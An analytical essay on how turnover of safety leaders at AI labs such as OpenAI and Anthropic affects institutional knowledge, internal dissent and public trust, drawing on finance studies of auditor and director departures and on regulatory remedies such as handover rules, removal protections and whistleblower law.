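Boards seem to distinguish between kinds of failure. *The impact of information security breach incidents on CIO turnover* (2019) found that chief information officers were more likely to lose their jobs after breaches caused by faulty systems, but not after those caused by fraud or human error. The study covered 348 companies and excluded departures due to retirement, promotion or death, according to an LSE blog post about it. If the same faulty systems cause another breach after the officer is replaced, a careless researcher could attribute it to the new officer.

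Directors may also dismiss people after a public scandal to protect their own reputations. Lamoreaux, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditor-provided nonpublic signals of misreporting and CFO dismissal* that studies of public failures cannot separate this motive from a real wish for better financial reporting, and therefore examine warnings that auditors gave in private.

Other biases make turnover look less harmful than it can be. Suppose half of the departing officers were weak, with a 12% yearly chance of a serious error in their area, and half were strong, with a 4% chance. If every successor is average, with an 8% chance, replacing the weak officers helps as much as replacing the strong ones hurts. A study of all the departures together would find no average effect, although each departure changed the risk by four percentage points. This is one reason the comparison with the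 successor's expertise in the Chinese study is useful.

Studying sudden deaths avoids most of these problems, because they happen to weak and strong officers alike and companies do not choose the timing. But such deaths are rare, and they provide little evidence about what happens when an officer resigns after losing an argument. That kind of exit may also discourage colleagues from objecting.

### How much of this applies to AI labs

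The finding about sudden losses probably applies best to AI labs, because any industry can lose unwritten knowledge when someone leaves suddenly. The effect was also stronger at complex companies, and a frontier lab's risk function is complex and changes constantly. It is not public how much notice OpenAI had of Johannes Heidecke's departure, so it is unclear how closely the departure resembles a sudden loss.

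Some findings suggest that turnover has hurt OpenAI less than its record implies. The Chinese companies did better when the old audit head moved to another job in the company, as all three of OpenAI's heads of Preparedness did, and when the successor had at least as much expertise as the predecessor. Saachi Jain was also experienced when she took over safety systems at OpenAI.

Safety leadership at the labs changes faster than in any of the cases these studies cover. American Banker's *Banks seek new blood to fill evolving CRO role* reports that chief risk officers at the 50 largest American banks had been in post for an average of 3.54 years in 2018, down from 4.1 years the year before. The named heads of Preparedness lasted 7.3 months. In Taiwan, the accounts recovered after one period. If that period is a year, and if a lab recovers at the same speed, a bank whose risk officers serve 3.54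 years would spend about 28% of its time recovering, while a lab that changes its safety leader every seven months would never fully recover. No one has tested whether the harm accumulates in this way, and people who expect frequent changes may get better at handovers.

Fast growth adds to the problem. The accounting study attributes the harm to inexperienced newcomers as well as departures, and OpenAI's technical workforce has roughly doubled each year. The auditors whose departures did the most harm had four to eight years' experience. Few people at OpenAI have been there that long, so few could cover for a missing leader.

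Banks have supervisors who license and inspect them, order them to fix problems and can restrict their business. AI labs have some legal duties to publish and follow safety frameworks, but no such supervisor. The Shenzhen study suggests that turnover does more harm at a lab for this reason, since vacancies mattered more where fewer outsiders were watching. The difference should not be overstated, because Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its supervisors had found many of its problems. The assessors whom OpenAI admitted in November 2026 could provide some of this outside scrutiny, but without a supervisor's powers.

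Labs also have few past losses to learn from. A bank can compare a risk officer's forecasts with decades of defaults, and a newcomer can study the same records. At a lab, much of the case for a decision depends on the judgement of people who have seen several generations of models. Losing these people does more harm if their judgement is good, but that is hard for the lab to assess, and it might keep a poor safety leader for years because nothing has gone badly wrong yet.

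The findings on reporting lines need the most care when applied to AI labs. OpenAI's head of safety systems reports to research executives and has no publicly known right to go to the board, which is closer to the arrangement at the banks that did worse in 2008. Executives also appoint the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and in Britain the benefits of good internal audit disappeared when chief executives helped choose the head of audit. But the bank studies measured returns to shareholders. The worst harms from an AI model would fall mostly on people who own no shares in the lab, so a structure that protects investors might still leave the public exposed. A strong risk function also benefited bank shareholders only once the crisis came, and the labs have not yet had a crisis on that scale.

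Researchers could copy one method from the finance studies with fairly little effort. Late and corrected filings are useful measures because anyone can date them, and the same is true of the safety reports that labs publish. For each major release, researchers could record whether the report came out on time, late or never, and whether the lab later corrected it. They could then compare releases during a vacancy or within six months of a change in leadership with the rest. OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a report would be one entry. The sample would be small for years, and a punctual report can still be wrong about what the model can do.

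## What outsiders can infer from a departure, and what it costs a lab in trust

People outside a lab can read its safety reports and see when they are published, but they can't see most of the work behind them. They don't know which tests the staff dropped, how hard testers tried to get a model to show dangerous abilities, or whether an executive overruled a warning. Many therefore rely on someone they trust inside the lab, and if a respected researcher leads its safety work and stays, they take that as a sign that the work is real.

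A safety leader who stays at a lab vouches for it, often without making any public statement. This assurance is worth something only if the leader sees the important results, would lose their reputation by giving false assurance, and is free to leave or speak out when things go wrong.

Outsiders' trust in a lab can depend on particular people, as the reactions to Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leaving OpenAI in May 2024 show. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of these reactions in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024). The AI researcher David Krueger had been telling people that at least some OpenAI staff understood and cared about the gravest risks, and now wrote that the list of such staff was getting shorter. Mowshowitz considered Sutskever and Leike the two people whose exit would most reduce his confidence in the company, leaving aside Sam Altman and the board.

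A departure can reduce outsiders' trust in a lab in two ways. It may be evidence that something is wrong, and it also removes someone whose presence reassured them. The second loss occurs even if the reason for leaving is innocent. If a head of safety resigns to care for a parent, outsiders have no reason to think worse of the lab, but they may never have heard of the successor, and it could take them a year or two to learn whether that person's presence should reassure them.

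### A promise that lost its guarantor

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. The promise impressed people because it gave a specific figure and because Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, was to lead the team.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never got close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team received far less in quarterly budgets, and senior managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources were anonymous, but five of them supported Leike's public account of struggling for compute.

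OpenAI had also left the promise vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. The difference is large, particularly at a fast-growing company. The table is for a hypothetical lab that has 100 units of compute a year when it makes such a promise and doubles its capacity every year.

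| Year | Lab's capacity | Team's share if it gets 20 units a year | Team's share if it gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Zack Stein-Perlman, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, made the same point and was puzzled that people thought the commitment was big. The promise became cheaper to keep every year, which makes the refusals harder to excuse. If most of the compute was due at the end, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team after ten months, but doing so meant the team would never receive that compute.

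Kahn's sources thought only Sutskever had enough influence inside the company to win the argument for compute. He had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never came back to work after Altman returned. Some journalists reported that he was still leading the team remotely, but people familiar with the team denied this. The team had therefore lost the person who could hold the company to its promise about six months before the resignation, and anyone watching only for resignations would have noticed too late.

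One source disagreed with the others and said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, even a co-founder with a board seat could not get OpenAI to deliver it, and outsiders were wrong to treat his involvement as a guarantee.

The damage to trust went beyond one team. Kahn asked whether people should believe OpenAI's other public commitments, and an insider quoted by Vox said employees gradually stopped believing the company would do what it said. Outsiders who share these doubts will distrust the next promise too, even if a different executive makes it sincerely.

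### How far one departure should change an opinion

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how much a departure should change an outsider's mind. The outsider starts with a probability that the lab's risk function is weakened, and then asks how much more often this kind of departure happens at weakened labs than at sound ones. Statisticians call the answer the likelihood ratio. The rule is

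odds after the departure = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab's risk function is weakened, or odds of 30 to 70 (0.43). A safety leader then resigns in protest, which is four times as likely at a weakened lab. The odds rise to 1.71, a probability of about 63%. If the leader had instead moved quietly to a rival, which is perhaps 1.25 times as likely at a weakened lab, the probability would have risen only to about 35%.

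In a hypothetical group of 100 labs, 30 have weakened safety work and 70 are sound. If 40% of the weakened labs and 10% of the sound ones have a protest resignation in a given year, 12 of the 19 labs with resignations, or 63%, are weakened. The other 37% are sound, which is a sizable share. Sensible people sometimes resign in protest from a sound lab because they wanted its safety work to be even better or because they lost an argument in which they were wrong.

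The result also depends on where the outsider started.

| Probability before | After a quiet move to a rival | After a protest resignation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 31% |
| 30% | 35% | 63% |
| 60% | 65% | 86% |

This is one reason people disagreed so much about the events of May 2024. Thane Ruthenis, another commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, already believed that OpenAI's alignment staff had no power to change its direction, and thought the resignations made this problem visible to others without making it worse. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* suggested that the departures might point to a wider split in the company, but were at least as likely to be the last of the dissent. If they were the last of it, the calm that followed would not have been reassuring, because the people most likely to object had left.

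A leader's decision to stay is evidence too. With the same invented rates, a year without a protest resignation lowers the probability of a weakened function from 30% to 22%. If vesting equity and gagging terms prevent four out of five protests at both kinds of lab, the rates fall to 8% and 2%. A protest is still four times as likely at a weakened lab and still raises the probability to 63%, but a year without one lowers it only from 30% to 29%. Outsiders can therefore take almost no reassurance from silence when such terms are in place, though the terms do little to weaken a protest as evidence.

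### Several departures with one cause

If three leaders resign in protest in the same month, outsiders can multiply the odds by four for each resignation only if the resignations are independent, meaning that each is as informative as it would be without the others. The odds would then increase by a factor of 64, raising the probability from 30% to 96%.

Suppose instead that a single budget dispute drives all three out, and would have done so at a sound lab too. Outsiders have then learned of only one dispute. If such disputes are four times as likely at a weakened lab, the probability that the lab is weakened should be 63%, the same as after one resignation. A large walkout may still be somewhat more informative than a single exit, because it suggests that the dispute was serious. If the second and third resignations were each 1.2 times as likely at a weakened lab, given the first, the probability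 would be 71%.

OpenAI's Superalignment team seems to fit this pattern. Denied requests for compute were among the issues that led several members to resign in the same week, according to a summary on the news site OODA Loop. These exits are good evidence of one shared grievance but should not count as several separate warnings.

The same mistake is easier to make with quiet departures, because there are more of them. By late August 2024, Fortune had named eight more people who had left OpenAI, including the co-founder John Schulman. Close colleagues rarely leave independently of one another. If these eight exits were treated as independent, and each were 1.25 times as likely at a weakened lab as at a sound one, together they would raise the probability that the lab is weakened from 30% to 72%, which is more than a protest resignation does.

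Mowshowitz asked three chatbots to list the ten people, past or present, who had mattered most to OpenAI's work on the safety of very advanced AI. On average, over 70% of the people named had left, and he thought this could not be a coincidence. But four of the eight people who had left on one list, including Dario Amodei, went to Anthropic around the time of its founding, so their departures are closer to one event than to four. A list of the most important people in a company's history will also include many who have left, particularly in an industry where few stay for long.

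Exits from one lab are weak evidence about another. In February 2026, Tech Brew grouped together exits from three labs, including those of two xAI co-founders whom Elon Musk implied he had pushed out. An outsider assessing Anthropic should consider the Anthropic resignation in that group but can largely ignore the rest.

Exits are more likely to be independent when the people worked in different teams, left months apart and did not go to the same employer. Two such people describing the same kind of pressure may be better evidence than ten people leaving together.

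### What the exits of directors and auditors predicted

Researchers have measured how well some departures predict trouble at ordinary companies. Independent directors, who sit on a company's board but don't work for it, resemble safety leaders in that they see confidential information and have reputations to protect. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) tracks 16,497 of them at 2,282 American companies from 1999 to 2010.

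Most directors leave because they reach retirement age, so the researchers first had to identify the surprising exits. They built a statistical model of how long directors stay, using factors such as age, other jobs and the company's performance. They counted an exit as a surprise if the director's estimated chance of staying another year was above 75%. About 30% of the 7,154 departures were surprises.

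They then checked whether, in the following twelve months, the company corrected its accounts because of irregularities, faced a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud, made a badly received takeover or had an extreme fall in its share price. In an average year, 18.8% of companies had at least one of these problems. After a surprise departure, the likelihood was 3.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher. The chance of a correction rose by about a quarter, from a base of 1.6%, and the chance of a lawsuit by slightly less, from a base of 3.8%. Expected departures did not predict any of these problems. These figures come from the December 2015 working paper, and the Review of Financial Studies published the study in 2017.

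An increase from 18.8% to about 22% implies a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.2, so a director's surprise exit is about as informative as the quiet move to a rival in the invented example, and much less informative than the protest. It is evidence, but someone who concluded from one such exit that a company was in trouble would usually be wrong.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues also tested whether the exits caused the trouble. They studied the deaths of 124 directors and found no significant rise in bad events overall, so the directors who left by surprise had probably done so because they saw problems coming. The researchers could not rule out that losing a director contributes to extreme falls in the share price. The sudden deaths of finance chiefs, by contrast, led to late and corrected accounts. A safety leader runs a specialist function every day, as a finance chief does, so a safety leader's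 departure could be both a symptom of trouble and a cause of more.

Gocek (2017), who summarised the study for investors, objected that the researchers used a model to decide which exits were surprising when they could have asked the former directors. The criticism is fair, though the directors might not have answered honestly. Gocek also concluded that clusters of surprise departures, which are rare, are a warning sign of worse performance.

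Auditors resemble safety leaders because their whole job is checking. *Auditor resignation and risk factors* (Ghosh and Tang, 2015) found that in the three years after an auditor resigned, the client was more likely to face a class-action lawsuit, have problems with its internal controls or lose its stock-market listing.

*Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018) covers 3,186 changes of auditor at American companies between 2000 and 2016, of which the companies reported 724 as resignations. In 944 cases the company announced the old auditor's exit before it had a new one, and half of these vacancies lasted more than two weeks. Signs of manipulated accounts and of bankruptcy risk were more common when an auditor had resigned and no successor was ready, but neither a resignation nor a vacancy was a reliable sign by itself. The measure of manipulation is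 crude, since it flagged over half of the companies in the sample. The finding is therefore better evidence about the combination of signals than about how many companies manipulated their accounts.

Investors seem to make a similar distinction. According to the same paper, Lynch's 2008 doctoral thesis found that share prices fell by an average of 2.9% when a company announced that its auditor had resigned and named no replacement. There was no significant reaction when a company announced the exit and the successor together.

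### Why the stated reason is a poor guide

American listed companies must disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates. *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (Eckstein and Granov, 2024) examined 3,825 resignations of directors and senior executives at S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024. The companies attributed only four of them to a disagreement. If just 5% of the resignations were really over a disagreement, that would be about 190, and the companies would have disclosed about 2% of them.

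At least two of the departures with no disclosed dispute seem to have involved one. Meta reported no disagreement when Peter Thiel left its board, but later press reports described Thiel's frustration with the company's spending on the metaverse. Tesla's chief accounting officer, Dave Morton, left after less than a month without stating a complaint, and reporters later learned that Morton had felt ignored over plans to take the company private. When companies admitted a disagreement, the press had often exposed it first.

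Eckstein and Granov describe why directors and companies both keep quiet. Directors who object in public get a reputation as troublemakers and may not find another board seat, and many own shares that would lose value. Companies want to avoid lawsuits and a falling share price. Safety leaders and their labs have similar reasons for keeping quiet.

OpenAI's exit terms had the same effect in May 2024, and some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity for fear of losing their shares. Outsiders had to interpret tone. Leike's first announcement was just "I resigned", and several commentators took the missing thanks as a warning. They turned out to be right, but a person may also write so little because they are tired. In his farewell, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. He could have been sincere, polite or under pressure, and nobody outside could tell which.

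Testimony from people who leave for a competitor is harder to interpret, because they have a motive to criticise their old employer but also a motive to avoid a quarrel in a small industry where they may need to change jobs again. Leike went to Anthropic soon after criticising OpenAI, but his complaint about compute is more credible because people who still had jobs to lose at OpenAI confirmed it. Daniel Kokotajlo's criticism is credible because he was willing to give up most of his family's wealth to remain free to make it.

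Companies have an interest in calling an exit routine, and sometimes it is, so outsiders can infer very little from the label. Roddel (2021), in *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*, describes a study of about 1,400 dismissed auditors. Companies' disclosures about their reasons did not help predict whether they would later correct their accounts, but the date of the dismissal did. Companies normally choose an auditor early in the financial year, and those that dismissed one after the first half were roughly 40% more likely to make a later correction.

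An outsider could also look at the timing of a safety leader's exit. A departure two weeks before a major release, or in the middle of an investigation, deserves more attention than one between projects. *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* supports this approach. It found that auditors who left abruptly, outside the usual window for a change, were more likely to have resigned, and that their clients had more control weaknesses and more delistings in the following year.

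### The signals in order

The table ranks the signals that outsiders can observe after a safety leader leaves, from most to least informative. The order is a judgement, because nobody has compared these signals at AI labs.

| Signal | What makes it informative | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the lab still blocks releases | Shows the risk function doing its job at a cost to the business | Rare, and outsiders don't see refused requests |
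| Missed commitments | The lab itself set the standard | Useless if the promise was vague |
| Length of the vacancy | Easy to date, and supported by research on auditors | A lab can rename or divide the post |
| Late or thinner safety reports | Regular, public and comparable over time | A full and punctual report can still be wrong |
| Successor's seniority and reporting line | Visible within weeks | Formal rank may not reflect real influence |
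| Stated reasons | May contain a claim that others can check | Both sides have motives to hide the truth |

A blocked release comes first because it is hard to fake, but it is informative mainly when it happens. If a lab releases six models a year and one model in ten deserves to be stopped, there is a 53% chance that none of the year's models should be blocked, so outsiders can infer little from a year of uninterrupted launches. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra counts in the company's favour, but less than it would have if its executives had not already favoured caution.

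A commitment is most useful when it has a number and a date. OpenAI could argue about what 20% over four years meant, but a promise of a specific number of chips by a specific month would have been much harder to dispute.

Outsiders can infer little from a vacancy at first, because hiring a senior person takes time. Replacing American finance chiefs who left without an immediate successor took eight months on average, so two months without a head of safety is no cause for alarm, but ten months with no search under way would be. An interim head weakens the signal but does not remove it, particularly if the lab never announces whether the appointment has become permanent.

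Safety reports are weaker evidence than vacancies because their quality is difficult to judge from outside. Length is a bad measure, since a lab can add pages while dropping the hardest tests. A better method is to check which tests from the last report published under the old leader appear in the next one, and whether the lab explains any that are missing. A lab may drop a test for a good reason, such as every recent model getting a perfect score.

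Outsiders can easily see the successor's rank and reporting line, and evidence from banks suggests they matter. But they are among the weaker signals, because an impressive title can hide a position with little authority, and a little-known successor who has the chief executive's confidence may achieve more than a famous one who lacks it.

The reasons people give for leaving are the weakest evidence, but a specific complaint can lead to better evidence. Leike's remark about compute was one person's account until others confirmed it, and then it became evidence of a missed commitment.

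### Who acted differently afterwards

Within a day of Leike's criticism in May 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a long reply. According to Axios, they wrote that they were not sure when their next models would reach their safety bar for release, and that it was fine if this caused delays. Mowshowitz thought the reply contained nothing new. OpenAI took a more concrete step that month when it released former staff from their gagging terms.

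Departures also gave critics material. Two non-profit watchdogs used insiders' accounts, legal documents and press coverage to compile *The OpenAI Files*, which questioned the company's leadership and safety culture and called for reforms, according to Fortune (2025). Former employees who talk can therefore affect a lab's reputation long after they leave, and more than those who leave silently.

The effect of departures on legislators and regulators is harder to establish. The senators who wrote to Altman in July 2024, days after Aleksander Mądry's move, could also have been reacting to the May resignations, the gagging terms or the employees' open letter. Resignations usually come with accusations, and an official who responds may care about those and very little about who holds the post.

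Investors' reactions are easier to measure at listed companies. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that share prices fell by 0.4% to 0.7% on average around the announcement of a surprise director departure. Prices seem to fall for longer when an auditor resigns. Choi, Mande and Son (2019), in *How do investors react to auditor resignations?*, found a decline that began 60 days before the announcement and continued for at least 30 days after it. The early start suggests that investors had already noticed other signs of trouble.

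Because Anthropic is listed, outsiders can look for a share-price reaction when someone leaves a frontier lab, but a single departure will rarely produce a clear answer. If the share price typically moves by 3% a day, it will often move by 8% over seven trading days for unrelated reasons. Only a change of about 16% would stand out, and that is more than twenty times the average reaction to a director's exit. Nobody could prove that a smaller fall was a response to the news, even if it was.

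Customers may care more about the product than about who checks it. In September 2026, some of OpenAI's users threatened to leave for Anthropic because they were angry that OpenAI had held back a model.

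## Rules and practices that could limit the damage

When a safety leader leaves, a lab can lose knowledge, the remaining staff can become less willing to object, and outsiders can trust the lab less. These harms need different remedies. A thorough handover file doesn't help an employee who is afraid of dismissal, and a successor can't learn from a public notice why a threshold is where it is. Financial regulators have written rules for most of these problems, while AI labs still rely largely on their own policies.

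| Harm | Remedy | Who already uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | Written handover | Large British financial firms |
| Lost knowledge | Fixed, overlapping terms | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, in part |
| Silence | Board approval before removal | Banks in the EU |
| Silence | Minimum term of office | Banks in India |
| Silence | Whistleblower protection | Frontier developers in California, by law |
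| Lost trust | Public notice of a departure | US-listed companies, for auditors, directors and top officers |
| Some of each | Outside evaluators | OpenAI and Anthropic |

### Handovers that include opinions

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has an unusually detailed handover rule, *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material*. It requires a firm to take all reasonable steps to give a new senior manager and that manager's superiors, by the day the manager starts, everything they could reasonably expect to need for the job. The firm must also have a written handover policy and keep records of what it did. The rule also applies when a manager's duties change but nobody leaves, so at a lab it would cover a reorganisation like OpenAI's in July 2026.

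Under the guidance attached to the rule, handover material should cover possible breaches and regulators' unresolved concerns, identify which problems to deal with first, and include "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures". A departing head of testing would therefore pass on a model's score and say whether they trusted the test. The firm should take reasonable steps to get the predecessor to contribute, perhaps by writing a handover certificate, though the FCA accepts that this will sometimes be impractical.

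Someone who has died or just been dismissed cannot write a handover certificate. *SMCR Handover Procedures, Living Will* (2019), from the British financial industry body TISA, describes the usual solution, a "living will" that senior managers update frequently with current issues and how they handled them. If a safety leader updated one every month, the lab would lose at most a month of notes in a sudden exit. The lab would also depend less on the goodwill of someone who may be leaving angry.

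The FCA's *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime* applies the handover rule to banks, larger insurers and some other big financial firms. No AI lab has to follow it, but any lab could adopt it voluntarily. Nobody seems to have measured whether it has improved decisions at British firms. The best indirect evidence is that a finance chief's retirement does little harm to a company's accounts, while a finance chief's sudden death does a lot.

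A lab can comply on paper by letting its lawyers remove every opinion from the handover file. It could check for this by asking each new safety leader, after three months, to list the important things they had to find out for themselves. If their predecessor knew most of those things, the handover was poor, even if the file was long.

A log kept while the leader is still in the job would preserve more. Each entry would record a decision, the rejected options, any objections, and the deadline for meeting each condition. India's central bank has a similar requirement for commercial banks, whose compliance monitoring software must record who approved any deviation or delay (Reserve Bank of India, 2026).

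Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. The logs could help investigators reconstruct events long after the people involved have left. But they mostly show what people did, and a successor will learn the reasons only if somebody wrote them down.

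Fixed terms preserve knowledge only if they overlap. If the six members of a safety committee serve one-year terms that all end on the same day, the new committee may start with no experience. If one term ends every two months instead, at least one member will always have served ten months or more. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could get the same benefit by staggering its members' terms. A deputy provides similar overlap for a single post, unless a reorganisation removes both people at once.

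### Who may remove a safety leader

In the EU, executives cannot remove a bank's head of risk on their own. *Title VII Prudential Supervision*, which contains the rules on bank capital, requires prior approval from the management body in its supervisory function, which oversees the executives. The head of risk must also have direct access to that body. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA, explains that the risk function must be able to warn it independently of senior management.

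It matters who gives the approval. The British version, in the PRA's *Risk Committee* rules as of 2016, requires approval from "the management body" without specifying its supervisory function. British boards usually include executives, so executives may take part in the decision. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee would be a better choice than the full board, because Sam Altman no longer sits on the committee.

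Such a rule would help a head of safety who has already asked for two delays this year and is afraid to ask for a third. A research chief who wanted to replace that person would have to explain why to the directors, who could then ask for the head of safety's side.

The Reserve Bank of India's rules, dated 31 July 2026, require banks to appoint their compliance chief for at least three years. A bank may transfer or remove the chief early only in exceptional circumstances, with the board's prior approval and after giving the bank's supervisor detailed reasons. The chief cannot report to a business division or have business targets, and the board or its audit committee reviews their performance appraisal.

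The word "transfer" would matter at a lab, because all three named heads of Preparedness at OpenAI moved to other jobs in the company. If a rule mentioned only removal, a company could argue that it didn't cover a move the holder had accepted.

A three-year minimum term is about five times as long as those heads lasted on average. But it would bind only the employer. It would not have kept Jan Leike or Miles Brundage at OpenAI, since both chose to resign.

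India may soon extend these protections. The Reserve Bank of India's *RBI invites comments on Harmonisation and Consolidation of Instructions* (2026) announced draft rules in June that would apply from January 2027. The draft (Reserve Bank of India, 2026) proposes that chief risk officers and heads of internal audit should also ordinarily serve at least three years. If a manager wants to take a risk against the chief risk officer's advice, without adequate measures to reduce it, the decision would pass to the next level up and the bank would have to report the case to its board.

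This last idea would suit a lab especially well. No research manager could single-handedly overrule the head of testing, and the reports would give directors a list of refused safety requests, which outsiders don't have. A lab could weaken the rule by accepting trivial measures as "adequate", so the head of testing should record whether they consider the measures enough.

Executives can also force out a safety leader without dismissing them. They can cut the team's budget, move its best people or stop inviting its head to meetings, then wait for the leader to resign, which needs nobody's approval. Joshua Achiam kept a senior-sounding title at OpenAI after losing a whole team. A rule on removal would therefore also need to cover abolishing the post and large cuts to its staff or duties.

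There is little direct evidence that protected officers object more often or more successfully. The studies of banks in 2008 support direct reporting to the board, but those banks had chosen their own reporting lines.

### Private meetings with directors

If an Indian bank's compliance chief reports to the chief executive, the audit committee must also meet the compliance chief privately every quarter, without the chief executive or other senior managers. A fixed meeting is safer for the compliance chief than a right to ask for one, because a request can look like an accusation, while managers cannot tell from a routine meeting whether the compliance chief raised a complaint.

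OpenAI could introduce this easily because it already has a safety committee of directors. The head of safety could meet the committee four times a year, and it could also ask for a list of decisions that went against that person's advice.

Directors could hold an exit interview too. A departing safety leader is likely to be more open with an independent director than with a personnel manager who works for the people the leader disagreed with. The director could ask which objections the company had rejected, which promises it had not yet kept and who else knew about them. These questions are just as useful when the leader is moving to another job at the company.

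People may still hold back criticism if they need a reference or have shares to protect. A second interview six months later could help, as long as the lab has settled the person's equity by then. The directors would also have to keep notes, or the board would lose the knowledge when they left.

### What whistleblowers can and cannot report

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives some lab employees legal protection when they report serious dangers. Under the state's labour code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack (2025), a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The developer also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The terms OpenAI attached to departing employees' equity until 2024 could not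 lawfully block a report of this kind today.

The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel through which employees can report dangers. Anyone who makes a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, the company must share reports and its responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This lets a concern reach the board even when the lab has no head of safety.

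If the company retaliates, the employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge deciding whether to temporarily block the punishment must also consider whether letting it stand would frighten other employees into silence.

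LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, identifies several gaps. The protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and it is unclear how many people that includes. A head of safety would almost certainly qualify, but an engineer who happened to see a dangerous result might not. The protection excludes contractors and outside evaluators, although labs use both for testing. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects relatives, which could matter in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI.

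The risk must also be catastrophic, meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This threshold is far below OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm, but an employee who notices a strange test result often cannot estimate how many people it might hurt, and may stay silent to be safe. One supporter of broader protections told the San Francisco Public Press that the final text was disappointing because legislators had narrowed it to certain people and certain threats.

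All employees also have legal protection if they report a suspected breach of the law to the authorities, and they don't need to estimate the harm. LawAI points out that a large developer breaks SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own published safety framework. If a framework promised that a named post would never stay empty for more than 60 days, any employee could report a longer vacancy as a breach. The fine for such a breach can reach $1 million. This remedy works only if frameworks contain specific promises, though, and labs may respond by promising less.

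The state can fine a company only up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which a lab at the law's $500 million revenue threshold earns in about eleven minutes. A lawsuit by the employee, who could win damages and a court order, is a more serious deterrent.

SB 53 would probably not have protected Tomek Korbak if, as he said, OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. The law protects reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR, a private non-profit, is neither. A lab could protect such communication in its contracts with outside evaluators by stating which staff may talk to them about what and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

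### Public notice, and a right of reply

Listed companies in the United States must tell investors when their auditor changes. The company has four business days to file a report, called a Form 8-K, which has to state:

1. whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again or was dismissed, and when;
2. whether the board or its audit committee approved the change;
3. whether the auditor had qualified its opinion on the accounts in either of the past two years;
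4. whether the two sides had any serious disagreement over accounting or the audit in that period, even if they later resolved it.

The company must also show its report to the former auditor and ask for a letter to the regulator saying whether the auditor agrees with it. The company then publishes the letter, normally within ten business days of the report. The company cannot easily describe a dispute as routine when the auditor is about to comment publicly.

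Directors get a similar right of reply when they resign over a disagreement. That rule has worked badly, judging by how few disagreements Eckstein and Granov found. It may have done worse than the auditor rule because a director's complaint has to be disclosed only if it caused the resignation, which is easy to deny, whereas a disagreement with an auditor has to be disclosed whether or not it caused the departure.

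The rules require less for other senior people. A company must report within four business days when its chief executive, president, or head of finance, accounting or operations leaves the post, but it doesn't have to explain why. The same applies to the few other executives whose pay it publishes. Most heads of safety are in neither group, so the rule doesn't cover their departures.

A company might not have to file a report even when a senior safety officer leaves the post. For example, if Jared Kaplan gave up his duties as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer but remained its chief science officer, Anthropic would probably not have to report the change.

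A rule for labs could adopt the deadline in the Indian draft, which would require a bank to report the appointment, early transfer or exit of a chief risk officer within five working days, with reasons. The draft also covers interim appointments, so a bank could not conceal a vacancy by appointing a stand-in. Banks would send these reports only to the supervisor, but to repair trust, a lab would need to publish its notice.

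Stated reasons are unreliable, so a lab's notice should focus on facts that others can check: the date, who now holds each duty, whether the appointment is permanent and whether the directors have interviewed the person leaving. That person could add a statement but would not have to. Such a notice would have answered several questions about OpenAI's July 2026 changes that were still open in December, including whether Saachi Jain is the permanent head of safety systems.

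### Duties the labs already have

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves risk assessments. Under an earlier version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could also anonymously notify the officer of possible breaches. That arrangement fails if the post is vacant or the complaint is about the officer. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised policy on reporting and retaliation that gives staff more reporting channels and lets them ask informally whether something might be a breach.

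A simple improvement would be to name a deputy who can give or refuse approval in the officer's place, so that a sudden vacancy doesn't tempt the company to appoint whoever is available. The company could also publish who holds the post.

When OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations. Fortune (2024) reported that by September it had the authority to delay a launch until the company dealt with safety concerns. Its members then were Zico Kolter, the chair; Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo; retired general Paul Nakasone; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer.

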